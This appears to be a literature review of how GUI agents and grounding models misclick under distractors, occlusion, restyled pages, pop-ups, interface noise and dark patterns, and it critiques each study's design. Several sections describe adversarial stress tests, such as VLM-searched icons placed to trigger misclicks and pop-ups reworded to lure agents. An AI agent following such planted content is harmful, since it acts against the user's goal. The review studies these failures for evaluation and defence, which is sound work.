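A model can also click when the element it was asked to find is not there. Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, distinguish confusion, where a model selects a distractor, from fabrication, where it gives coordinates for an element that does not exist. Their test, GUI-HalluBench, has 2,000 items, half from English interfaces and half from Chinese.

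A confusion item might ask for the "Tennis" icon on a screen that also has a "Table Tennis" icon, and the score is the share of targets the model locates correctly. A fabrication item might ask for PowerPoint on a screen without it, and the score is the share of such requests the model rejects. About 40% of the items test confusion and 60% test fabrication. Zhang, Jing and colleagues say this mix of items reflects how common the two are in real interfaces, but it doesn't measure how models' errors divide between them.

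On the English items, Qwen3-VL-8B located 62.2% of the targets that had a confusable neighbour or lookalike, and rejected 67.8% of the requests for missing elements. UGround-7B, a model trained for grounding, located 55.7% and rejected 38.0%. Several other grounding models also rejected fewer than half of these requests, probably because nearly all their training examples had a target. If asked to click "Review details" when it has scrolled out of view, such a model may click "Pay now" instead of reporting that "Review details" is missing.

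These scores do not record where the wrong answers landed. A model that fails to find "Tennis" may not have chosen "Table Tennis". If a model gives coordinates for a missing PowerPoint icon, they may fall on the Word icon, and OmniParser would then record a click on an element. Confusion and fabrication differ in whether the target exists, while the four error types describe where the click went. The 60% share of fabrication items is therefore consistent with the finding that most misses hit other elements, especially since the ten-model analysis excluded requests for missing targets.

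Zhang, Jing and colleagues also asked models to list every element on the screen with its position. Models that did this well tended to do better on the confusion and fabrication items. The researchers conclude that poor parsing of the screen causes the errors, but the correlation can't establish that because the models also differ in size, training and general ability.

### Clicks on neither candidate

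The apparent conflict with *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, August 2026) is sharper. This benchmark has 994 questions in 497 pairs. Both questions in a pair use the same screenshot and refer to the same element, called the anchor. One might ask for the element to the left of "Save" and the other for the element to its right. Each question's target is the other's distractor, so a model that always clicks the most eye-catching element can get at most one of them right. The questions cover seven spatial relations, and 290 of them use real screenshots from UI-Vision, while the rest use generated ones.

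The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, hit 31.3% of the targets. Jahin and Parvez checked whether each prediction fell in the target's box, the distractor's box or neither. On real screenshots, 96.2% of predictions across all models fell in neither box, as did 87.8% of those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Of the predictions that fell in one of the boxes, 75% were in the target's box for all models together and 91% for these two.

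However, "neither" includes every other element on the screen. The median target on a real screenshot covers 0.05% of the image, the area of a 32-pixel square on a 1920 by 1080 screen, so the two boxes together cover about a thousandth of the screen. The counts imply that about 0.7% of all predictions hit the chosen distractor, a share called the intrusion rate. On a screen with 100 elements, a model that always clicked a wrong element at random would have an intrusion rate of only about 1%, even though all its errors would be element errors.

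Many of the misses seem to involve another element. Clicks on or near the anchor made up 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. The anchor may have distracted the models more than the distractor the benchmark designers chose, presumably because the instruction mentions the anchor by name.

The two studies measure different things:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Jahin and Parvez |
|---|---|---|
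| Instruction | Refers to the target in many ways | Places the target in relation to other elements |
| Wrong element | Any detected element, including text | One distractor chosen in advance |
| Percentage of | Wrong clicks | All predictions |
| Models | Ten, mostly trained for grounding | Nineteen, mostly general VLMs |
| Result | 74% to 88% hit another element | 96.2% on real screenshots hit neither the target nor the chosen distractor |

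Both studies used UI-Vision, and in the first, most of every model's misses on that benchmark landed on other elements. Running the same detector on the "neither" clicks from GUI-Primitives would show directly whether the results agree, but neither team reports doing so.

Some of the difference between real and generated screenshots may come from technical problems. In a breakdown of seven models, six hit exactly 0% of the targets on real screenshots, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which hit 36.3% on generated ones. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B hits 24.0% of the UI-Vision targets with ordinary instructions. Jahin and Parvez found that some companies' systems shrink large images before the model receives them and return coordinates for the smaller version. They corrected for this, but some coordinates may still have been wrong, since six models scored exactly 0%. Tiny targets and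 harder instructions could also explain the low scores.

The claim that most errors on generated screenshots are slight imprecision is unconvincing because it rests on a looser score, which accepts any click within twice the target's diagonal from its centre. The median target on these screenshots covers 1.3% of the image. For a square target of that size on a widescreen image, the accepted radius is more than 40% of the screen's height. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 61.6% by this standard, although it answers nearly half of all the questions with a default point in the top left corner.

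When the researchers put numbered marks on the target and the distractor, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%. It could evidently work out most of the relations once it no longer had to find the candidates on the screen. Two other models rose to 52% and 57%, but guessing between two marks would give 50%, so their gains are weak evidence that they understood the relations.

Models had trouble judging whether one element was inside another and whether an element was partly covered. When they clicked one of the two candidates, their choice was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In one example with two "Reset" buttons, four leading models clicked the partly hidden one whether the instruction asked for that button or the visible one. Jahin and Parvez suggest that its unusual appearance drew the clicks. These questions used only generated screenshots.

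### How wording changes errors

Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, varied only the instruction for each screenshot and target. They chose 100 elements from Windows screenshots, favouring those that a model might confuse with something nearby or similar, and prepared 1,712 valid instructions, about 17 per element. For example, the same button might be described as "the Omega symbol in the Insert ribbon" or as the omega button immediately to the right of "Equation".

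The share of instructions that led to a miss ranged from 13.5% for OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025, to 77.4% for Jedi-7B. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro did not predict these results well. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored much higher than Operator on that benchmark but missed on more instructions here (20.6%).

The information in an instruction mattered more than its phrasing. Models missed more often when an instruction gave only the target's position, not its appearance. Spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases had little effect, with miss rates below 7% for all but the two Jedi models. The team made these changes only to the clearest instructions, so the low rates may not hold for harder ones.

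This is consistent with a model choosing among competing elements. "The button next to Equation" contains the name of a neighbour but no visual detail to rule that neighbour out, much like the anchor in GUI-Primitives. But Jandial and colleagues did not record which elements the wrong clicks hit, so they can't show that the neighbours received the extra clicks.

Cropping the screenshot around the target raised miss rates for eight of the twelve models in this study, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose rate rose from 20.6% to 33.2%. These results may differ from those in *ScaleDiag* because of the choice of targets. Jandial and colleagues favoured large, clearly visible elements, and Liu and colleagues found that cropping generally harms accuracy on targets that already take up more than 2% of the screen.

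The team also built a system that searches for valid instructions on which a given model fails, then tested other models on those instructions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed on 34.4% of the 32 instructions that UGround-V1-7B had failed on, compared with 20.6% of the main set. Operator failed on 12.5%, slightly below its usual rate. Some instructions are therefore hard for several models, just as some distractors attract clicks from several models, but wording that makes a weaker model fail does not always affect a stronger one.

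## Experiments that add or change elements on the screen

Zhang and colleagues counted wrong clicks, but a count can't show what caused them, so other researchers have changed the screen and run the model again. In 2026 one team stacked extra windows on a desktop, another pasted extra icons onto screenshots, and a third changed the styling and zoom of web pages.

### Extra windows

Zhao and colleagues built the test images for WinDeskGround (ICML 2026) from 585 screenshots of single Windows applications, such as Excel, Chrome and Spotify. A program pastes the window that contains the target onto a wallpaper of 2560 by 1440 pixels and adds other windows. It puts chat programs near the edge of the screen and browsers in the middle, as people tend to do. Each of the 1,356 instructions refers to one element in one of the original windows.

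Because a program assembles the desktop, the team could change one factor while holding the others constant. They varied the number of windows, how much of the target was visible, and the number of windows containing an element similar in meaning to the target. To find similar windows, they converted each element's text description into a vector and compared the vectors. If the target is a "Login" button, a window with its own "Login" button ranks high for similarity.

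One study tested five open models. The best three, UGround-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B, maintained a click accuracy between about 70% and 80% as the number of windows rose to 12. Adding similar windows also hardly changed their accuracy. Covering part of the target had a far larger effect. The three models hit more than 75% of fully visible targets but less than 20% of those with only 30% to 50% showing.

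Each window moves as a block, so the buttons beside the target are the same on a desktop with two windows as on one with twelve. If "Pay now" is next to "Review details" in the invoice window, for example, it stays there in every condition. The result therefore applies to distant clutter and not to flankers, the elements right beside the target.

In the similarity test, the program put the similar windows behind the target's window. The target's window may therefore cover the element that resembles the target, and its position in front is a clue to which of two "Login" buttons the user means. Zhao and colleagues chose this arrangement to separate similarity from occlusion, and acknowledge that it may understate the difficulty. Interference still occurred in one example they show, where UGround-7B clicked an identical icon in the background instead of the target, the "Like" button of a video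 player in the foreground.

The effect of occlusion is large, but it may have little to do with distractors. Covering half of a button removes information that the model needs to recognise it, so accuracy could fall sharply even if nothing else on the screen resembled the target. Distractors may still play a part. When another window partly covered the "Paste" item in a menu, UGround-7B clicked a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere. The team does not report how many of the misses were of this kind. It also does not report how often people find the same half-covered targets, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the models.

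Zhao and colleagues also combined the three factors into five levels of difficulty. The best models scored above 80% with a single window. The table gives InfiGUI-G1-7B's results on the four harder levels and a check of the labels.

| Level | Windows | Visible share of target | Click accuracy | Correct target boxes | Items with several valid targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% | 7.2% |
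| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 10–11% | 79.6% | 15.4% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B also hit about 10% to 11% of the targets at level 5, and UGround-7B hit 7.1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute these scores to the combined effect of occlusion and similar distractors. But with only two windows on the screen, the same amount of occlusion had already brought all three models below 20%. The extra windows and similar elements can therefore account for a further drop of less than ten percentage points for the two better models, though that could still be almost half of their remaining hits. Some of the similar windows at this level must also lie in front of the target, because the program uses similar windows first and moves them until they cover enough of it.

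Poor labels explain part of the low score. At level 5, a fifth of the target boxes are wrong, 17% of the targets are not clickable, and 15.4% of the items have more than one valid target. If these faults never occurred together and every faulty item counted as a miss, about 47% of the items would be sound, and a model that scored 11% on the whole level would score 23% on the sound items. Correcting for the faults could therefore raise the score to 23% at most, which is still far below 80%.

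### Extra icons

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites by pasting in real interface icons. The icons did not tell the agent to do anything, unlike the pop-ups in some tests of whole tasks. The researchers allowed little or no overlap with the target and rejected any icon that looked too much like it.

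A program picked some icons at random from a large library and pasted up to three at a time at random positions. A VLM picked the others by studying the screenshot and the instruction, then proposing icons and positions that might confuse another model. In each round, the researchers made three versions of the screenshot, ran a model on each and kept the most promising one. They added more icons to that version in the next round, for up to five rounds and fifteen tries per original screenshot.

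The team counted misses, meaning any click outside the target's box, and separately counted clicks on an icon the team had added. The second, stricter count is a form of intrusion rate. It leaves out cases where an added icon disturbs the model without attracting its click, for example when the model switches to a wrong button that was already there. Some misses still have the intended result because, according to *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), interfaces often offer one action through several elements, such as a checkbox and its label.

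The table gives the share of screenshots on which each outcome occurred at least once, counting only screenshots that the model had clicked correctly before any change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clicked correctly on 98% of them. The team had chosen these icons by testing them on UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| Model | Misses, random icons | Misses, chosen icons | Clicks on a chosen icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 3.2% | 22.2% | 15.3% |
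| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 7.6% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | about 23.4% | 51.7% | 23.3% |

Almost no clicks from any model landed on a random icon. Deliberately chosen icons attracted clicks, but on more than half of the screenshots where GUI-Owl-7B missed the target, it clicked something other than the chosen icon.

The two columns of misses are not a fair comparison, and Yang and colleagues describe it as approximate. The chosen icons had up to fifteen tries, while the figures for random icons stop at fifteen icons in total, which could mean as few as five tries at three icons per try. More tries for the random icons would probably narrow the gap, but probably not close it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first round's three tries, chosen icons made that model miss on 7.0% of screenshots, more than twice the rate for fifteen random icons.

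Icons chosen with GUI-Owl-7B worked equally well on Claude Sonnet 4.6, causing misses on 21.9% of screenshots. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models share a weakness, which is consistent with different models often clicking the same wrong element. However, the same VLM proposed both sets of icons, so the result may instead reflect similarity between the sets.

The study covered 19 models. Among the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models, the miss rate fell from about 38% at 2 billion parameters to about 25% at 32 billion. Models trained specifically for interfaces did not improve consistently with size, and OpenCUA-32B missed more often than OpenCUA-7B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most robust of the 19, but it dates from February 2026 and is well behind the leading models of late 2026.

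To see whether the icons had a lasting effect, Yang and colleagues kept testing new versions of a screenshot after the first miss. With chosen icons, UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed in 58.2% of these later tries and clicked an added icon in 22.7%. With random icons, it missed about as often (57.9%) but clicked an added icon in only 0.75%. They call the effect of chosen icons causal and that of random icons correlational.

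Pasting random icons onto a screenshot is also an intervention, so this distinction is not quite right. The model more likely missed repeatedly with random icons because it could barely handle those screenshots in the first place. It might have missed some of them on a second attempt even without any added icons. The team reports no control in which a model sees each unmodified screenshot as many times as the edited ones, so some of the misses in both conditions may be due to chance. But chance can't explain the clicks on chosen icons, since random icons received almost none.

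### What placement adds

The chosen icons differed from the random ones in both content and position. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the VLM's method of describing icons but pasted the icons at random positions. Both versions had fifteen tries per screenshot, so this comparison is much fairer than the one with random icons.

| Model and source of icons | Misses, chosen positions | Misses, random positions | Clicks on icon, chosen positions | Clicks on icon, random positions |
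|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, icons tested on the same model | 33.0% | 27.4% | 23.7% | 16.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, icons tested on GUI-Owl-7B | 34.4% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 13.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, icons tested on the same model | 51.0% | 42.0% | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, icons tested on UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 51.7% | 45.3% | 23.3% | 16.3% |

Choosing the position raised the miss rate by 5.6 to 9.0 percentage points and the rate of clicks on an added icon by 7.0 to 8.9 points. The second increase is larger in relative terms, at roughly 40% to 65%.

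UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed about 7.6% of the time with random icons, 27.4% with well-chosen icons at random positions, and 33.0% when both the icon and its position were chosen. The icon's content therefore seems to matter about three times as much as its position, though the true ratio is probably smaller because the random icons had fewer tries.

These figures do not measure proximity, because the VLM could propose any place that did not cover the target, and randomising the box may also have changed the icon's size. The wrong clicks were not especially close to the target. With chosen icons, half of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's misses landed more than 210 pixels from the target's centre. Icons placed at random positions still attracted clicks. These results suggest a failure of selection rather than crowding.

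### The worst of fifteen tries

A miss rate of 22% does not mean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would miss one target in five on a screen with an extra icon. The study counts a screenshot as missed if any of its versions led to a miss. If each try had the same independent probability $p$ of causing a miss, the probability of at least one miss in $n$ tries would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $n = 15$, a probability of only 1.7% per try is enough to give 22%.

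The tries are not independent, because icons accumulate and some screenshots are easier to disturb than others. Yang and colleagues report that UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed on about 6% of screenshots after one try and on 33% to 34% after all fifteen. If every screenshot had been equally vulnerable, a miss rate of 6% per try would have produced misses on about 60% of them by the end. The vulnerability is evidently concentrated in some of the screenshots.

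Even 6% is not an everyday rate, because a VLM picked those icons to cause confusion. Designers usually try to avoid that, though they sometimes put two similar buttons side by side by accident. The choice of screenshots, however, lowers the rate, because two specialised models had already clicked correctly on all 885. The set therefore leaves out many of the screens on which ordinary neighbouring elements cause errors.

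The worst-case miss rate also depends on which model proposes the icons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the usual VLM in that role, the miss rate for UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 33.0% to 42.4%. A low rate is still informative, because if fifteen attempts to cause a miss almost never succeed, ordinary screens with similar icons are unlikely to cause one. A high rate shows only that harmful arrangements exist and that a program can find them.

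### Changing the page or the instruction

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) changes a target's surroundings without adding elements. It takes 390 steps from recorded web tasks and renders each saved page in four versions: the original, one with a new visual style and a different order of elements, one zoomed out to 70%, and one with smaller text. Each version has a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

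The experiment tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models derived from it, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B. Each model answered with and without written reasoning, which gives 4,680 comparisons between an original page and a changed one for each type of change. The table counts the clicks that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Change to the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss in accuracy |
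|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom to 70% | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |
| New style and order | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 0.7 points |

Restyling and reordering the page changed the outcome in 14.9% of cases, and zooming changed it in 15.5%. Restyling and reordering helped almost as often as they hurt, while zooming hurt twice as often as it helped. The drop in performance was statistically significant in 9 of 12 tests for zooming, one for restyling, and none for smaller text.

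On the restyled pages, many targets had new neighbours, which may have helped in some cases and interfered in others. The experiment can't confirm this, because colours, shapes and order all changed together.

Zooming out is even harder to interpret as a test of how neighbouring elements affect models. It shrinks the gaps between elements, which should increase crowding, but it also moves each target and reduces its area by about half. Wang, Sikka and colleagues saw models click whatever element now occupied the target's original position, and they conclude that the models had memorised positions. In such cases the clicked element is a distractor because of its location, not its label or appearance.

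Relational instructions reduced accuracy far more than any change to the page. On the original pages, switching from direct to relational instructions lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1-7B, from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Zooming lowered GTA1-7B's accuracy by 3.6 points with direct instructions and 7.9 points with relational ones, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost slightly more with direct instructions (6.2 points) than with relational ones (5.4 points).

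Wang, Sikka and colleagues attribute the fall to poor spatial reasoning. Each relational instruction also names the interactive element nearest to the target, and that element could be responsible by acting as a flanker, like the anchors in GUI-Primitives. One recurring error they describe is clicking text that matches the instruction, such as the label "First Name" instead of the field below it. They do not report how many misses landed on the named neighbour, a count that would help separate the two explanations.

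An attempt to remove the weaknesses by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages made the model worse on average. Training on 6,500 examples with smaller text and zoomed pages lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points on direct instructions without written reasoning. With 25,000 examples of all kinds, accuracy on zoomed pages fell from 85.3% to 77.2% for direct instructions. Training on an equally large set of real examples from other sources also lowered accuracy, so the artificial pages were not the only problem. The training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what fuller training on varied pages could achieve.

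### The missing experiment on spacing

No published experiment seems to move a flanker step by step towards a fixed target on a screenshot and measure the effect on clicks. The window, icon and web page studies all change the target's surroundings, but none varies only the gap between the target and one flanker.

GUI-Primitives comes closest to testing for crowding, because Jahin and Parvez recorded the distance between the target and its paired distractor. The median distance is 18% of the screen's diagonal, but only about 4% for questions about the first or second item in a list and over 30% for questions about whether an element is inside another. The best models answered about 80% of the list questions correctly and did much worse on the others. The type of question changes along with the distance, and items in a list are easy to count, so the higher accuracy at short distances is not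 good evidence against crowding. Even 4% of the diagonal is about 88 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, much wider than the gaps in a toolbar.

A spacing experiment also has to account for the target's position on the screen. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted icons at each point of a 40 by 40 grid on ten high-resolution screenshots, in three formats, for 48,000 trials per model. All five models had weak regions, which differed between models. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were weak towards the right.

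The researchers then shifted whole ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite one. This moves the target but nearly always keeps its neighbours the same. Moving the target into a model's weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving it out raised accuracy by 8.1 points. Shifts within a region changed accuracy by less than one point. An effect as large as the one between regions could easily be mistaken for crowding, or hide it, in an experiment that widens the gap between target and flanker by moving the target. Moving only the flanker avoids this problem.

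Li and colleagues trace at least part of the effect to gaps in the training data. After they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples with no targets in one region of the screen, it scored 77.4% on a test covering the whole screen, compared with 94.1% when they added examples aimed at that region.

### Harmless clutter and harmful icons

Both the window study and the icon study tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A dozen windows hardly affected the model, but in the icon study it missed a third of the targets it had previously hit. Part of this difference disappears when the distractors are comparable. With up to three random icons on the screen, the model missed only about 2.4% of the targets, so distractors that had not been deliberately selected did little harm in either study.

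The similar windows in WinDeskGround were behind the target's window. A program chose them by their text descriptions alone, and nobody had tested whether they confused a model. In the icon study, the distractors were in full view, and the search continued until it found one that confused the model.

The two studies also measure the effect of distractors differently. WinDeskGround reports average accuracy over all items, so a screen on which extra windows help can cancel one on which they hurt. The icon study starts with screenshots that the model got right, so it can record new errors but not improvements. These two kinds of measure can give very different results. On the restyled web pages, about 12% of the clicks that were right on the original page became wrong, yet average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

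Scoring alone does not explain why clicks landed on the chosen icons and almost never on the random ones. The most plausible explanation is that most elements around a target have little effect, but a model can fail when one of them fits the instruction nearly as well as the target does. An invoice page with thirty unrelated links could then be safer than one with two buttons, "Review details" and "Review and pay". Neither study measures how often ordinary software contains such a pair.

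## Distraction over whole tasks

An agent carrying out a whole task has to choose each step itself, unlike a model in a single-click test, and something on the screen may change which step it chooses.

### Early tests with pop-ups

In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 1,198 simulated screens to test this, each with a goal and some unrelated content. On 662 screens, a pop-up appeared over a web shop's home page. The others had a false search result (250), an invented product among the recommendations (176) or misleading advice in a chat window (110).

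The model was given one screen and chose one action. The action was faithful if it served the user's goal, which for a pop-up meant closing or declining it. It was distracted if it followed the inserted content, and invalid if it matched none of the actions available on the screen. GPT-4o's rate of distracted actions averaged 9.1% across the four kinds of screen. GLM-4v had the highest average of the ten models, at 28.4%.

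Models might follow a pop-up because they fail to find the button that closes it. To check this, Ma and colleagues gave the models a list of the available actions along with the screenshot, without saying which were right. The table gives the results for pop-ups.

| Model | Input | Faithful | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot and list | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
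| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot and list | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| SeeClick | Screenshot | 6.6% | 2.2% | 91.2% |
| SeeClick | Screenshot and list | 78.3% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Some increase in distraction is expected, because a model can follow a distractor only if it can produce a valid action. This explains the result for SeeClick, a small model trained for interfaces. The share of its valid actions that followed the pop-up fell from about 25% to 14%.

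It does not explain the result for GPT-4o, whose invalid actions fell by only 6 points while its distracted ones rose by nearly 20, so many of the extra distracted actions must have replaced faithful ones. The model could hardly have overlooked the close button when the list included it, so it failed in choosing what to do. Ma and colleagues conclude that better perception alone will not keep agents focused on their goals. The list may also have influenced the choice by presenting the pop-up's offer as one more legitimate option. On the recommendation pages, however, the list slightly reduced GPT-4o's distraction, from 8.0% to 5.7%.

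The wording of the pop-up also mattered. In a small test with eight goals, Ma and colleagues reworded the "accept" button so that it also seemed to fit the user's goal. GPT-4o then followed the pop-up 39.5% of the time, up from 5.0%. Icons that fitted the instruction had a similar effect on single clicks.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted pop-ups into accessibility trees, so the models received them as text. They paused each agent just before a decision and asked for its next action. Most models, including GPT-4o, went wrong in 0% to 2% of these cases, compared with 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team interprets this as a sign that stronger models notice more and so are slightly easier to distract. Two models from one company are weak evidence for that, especially as GPT-4o never followed a pop-up. The pop-ups and tasks also differed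 from those of Ma and colleagues, so the lower rates can't be attributed to the text format alone.

### Noise on websites and phones

Both of these tests end after one action. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) lets agents continue and measures whether they finish the task. Of its 207 tasks, 172 use saved copies of real websites and 35 use Android apps. Each task has a clean version and a noisy one, and there are 42 kinds of noise, from cookie banners to slow loading.

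The team tested seven agent frameworks, which feed screens to a model and carry out its actions. Six ran on GPT-5.5 and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Every agent had three attempts at each version, with at most ten steps per attempt, and a task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 judged the recordings, and in a pilot study it agreed with human judges on task success 94% of the time.

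All seven frameworks completed fewer tasks with noise. The relative loss ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent, which runs on phones. The most successful framework, Self-Operating Computer, completed 85.6% of tasks without noise and 71.4% with it. The phone results are based on few tasks. AppAgent went from 14 completed tasks to 3, and Mobile-Agent-E went from 14 to 9.

Counting the best of three attempts understates the damage for a user who runs the agent once. If all tasks were equally hard, Self-Operating Computer's two scores would correspond to success in about 48% and 34% of single attempts, a relative loss of 28% instead of 17%.

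Safety scores, the share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence, also fell for every framework. Claude Computer Use dropped from 98.6% to 78.6% and AppAgent from 100% to 54.3%, while most of the other web agents lost much less. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because some kinds of noise can send the agent to a page that reads "You are hijacked!", which counts as unsafe, and the clean versions have no such page.

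Wu and colleagues sort the noise into four categories by how it affects the agent. Only some of the noise consists of distractors, as the table shows.

| Category | Loss of task success | Change in action path | Distractors | Delays, faults and other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 35.3% | 1.06 | Incoming calls | Slow loading, loading errors, sudden redirects |
| Logical | 26.7% | 0.96 | Misleading content | Dialect, ambiguous wording |
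| Behavioural | 23.1% | 0.80 | None obvious | CAPTCHA checks, sideways scrolling, menus that open on hover |
| Visual | 16.0% | 1.15 | Cookie banners, autoplaying videos, pop-ups with tiny close buttons | Small or faint text, blur, inverted colours |

Visual noise did the least harm to task success, but this category averages pop-ups with changes of font and colour, which add nothing to click on, so the result does not show that pop-ups are harmless. Among the visual changes, blurring the page caused almost no task failures, whereas embedding a second web page in the first caused every task to fail. Incoming calls also caused every task to fail. They are classed as temporal noise, although a full-screen prompt to answer the phone is plainly a distractor. The figures for single kinds of noise are rough because each kind was tested on only about five tasks on average. An average over all the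 distractors would be more useful here than the four categories, but Wu and colleagues do not group the results that way.

The third column measures how far the agent's path departed from its path on the clean version. A judge aligns the two sequences of steps and counts the substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ needed to turn one into the other. The action difference rate divides their sum by the number of steps in the clean run:

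$$\text{ADR} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If the clean run has four steps and the noisy run adds one to close a pop-up, the rate is 0.25. Even when the agent completed both versions, the average was 0.81, so most of the path had changed. Noise may not have caused all of this change, because agents rarely take exactly the same path twice. The results don't include a comparison between two clean runs of the same task, which would show how much of the 0.81 is ordinary variation.

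GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the most recent models in any of these whole-task tests. There seem to be no published results of this kind for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the size of the problem in the leading agents of late 2026 is unknown.

### Interruptions on Android

In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents in the middle of 152 tasks in seven popular Android apps. When certain words appeared on the screen, their software showed a permission request, low-battery warning or update prompt, or crashed the app. The agent's answer affected what happened next. For example, a map app closed if the agent refused it location access.

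In the main experiment, the models chose actions from the screenshot but took the coordinates from the app's description of its layout. Inaccurate coordinates therefore caused few of the failures, and most must have come from planning.

Success rates fell by 9 to 33 percentage points for all five models when they were interrupted. For the tasks that each model completed without interruptions, Chen and colleagues also report the share that it still completed with them. Together, these figures show how many tasks each model completed only without interruptions and how many it completed only with them.

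| Model | Completed without interruptions | Completed with interruptions | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |

GPT-4o completed 22 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them. Interruptions such as battery warnings are unlikely to help an agent shop, so these gains probably reflect chance differences between runs. Chance must also account for some of the losses, so the share of tasks retained, 67% for GPT-4o, exaggerates the effect of interruptions. The net loss, 13 tasks for GPT-4o and 50 for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, is a better measure.

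A further experiment separated the effect of an interruption from the difficulty of resuming the task afterward. Many dialogs include a button that dismisses them, such as "Close" next to "Install Now", and the agents usually chose it. With two buttons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B retained 96% of its tasks and AgentCPM-GUI-8B retained 82%. When the only button made the agent install the update and then return to the app, they retained 41% and 9%. These small models could generally resist a dialog they were free to dismiss, but had difficulty resuming the task after a detour.

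All of these interruptions are temporary. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness tests have focused on artificial or temporary changes and neglected the lasting differences between users' screens. A shopping app full of one customer's old orders and recommendations may contain many more plausible wrong targets than the fresh copy used in a benchmark.

### Advertisements and manipulative designs

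*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on nine kinds of dark pattern, which are website designs meant to manipulate visitors, for example into clicking the wrong thing. Two of the nine are advertisements. The team used a browser extension to add the designs to live pages on 55 consumer websites, and wrote 313 tasks in which agents would encounter them. One disguised advertisement was a "Start building your pizza" button labelled "Sponsored", which an agent ordering a pizza could easily mistake for the real button.

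For comparison, 29 people each did 10 to 20 of the tasks, believing they were in a study of online shopping. Afterwards, 25 of them said they had thought the designs were part of the websites. The five agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

People and agents fell most often for three designs: preselected paid extras, confusing wording such as double negatives, and fees that appeared only after a click. Neither kind of advertisement was among these three. Both groups avoided the three designs less than half the time. They avoided several others more than 85% of the time, including one that made the unwanted button more prominent than the alternative.

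These results are fairly encouraging about distractors. Preselected extras and hidden fees work when an agent leaves something unchanged, so they don't need to draw its click away from a target. The prominent button is much more like a "Pay now" button beside "Review details", since it competes with the target for the click, and agents mostly resisted it.

Agents can also ignore advertisements. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Operator did not click banners at the side of the page. Other agents tended to stop at the first element that suited the task, and in 30 runs none scrolled more than five times in a row, although the coupon they were looking for was further down. An advertisement near the top that seems to answer the request may therefore attract more clicks than one that is merely conspicuous.

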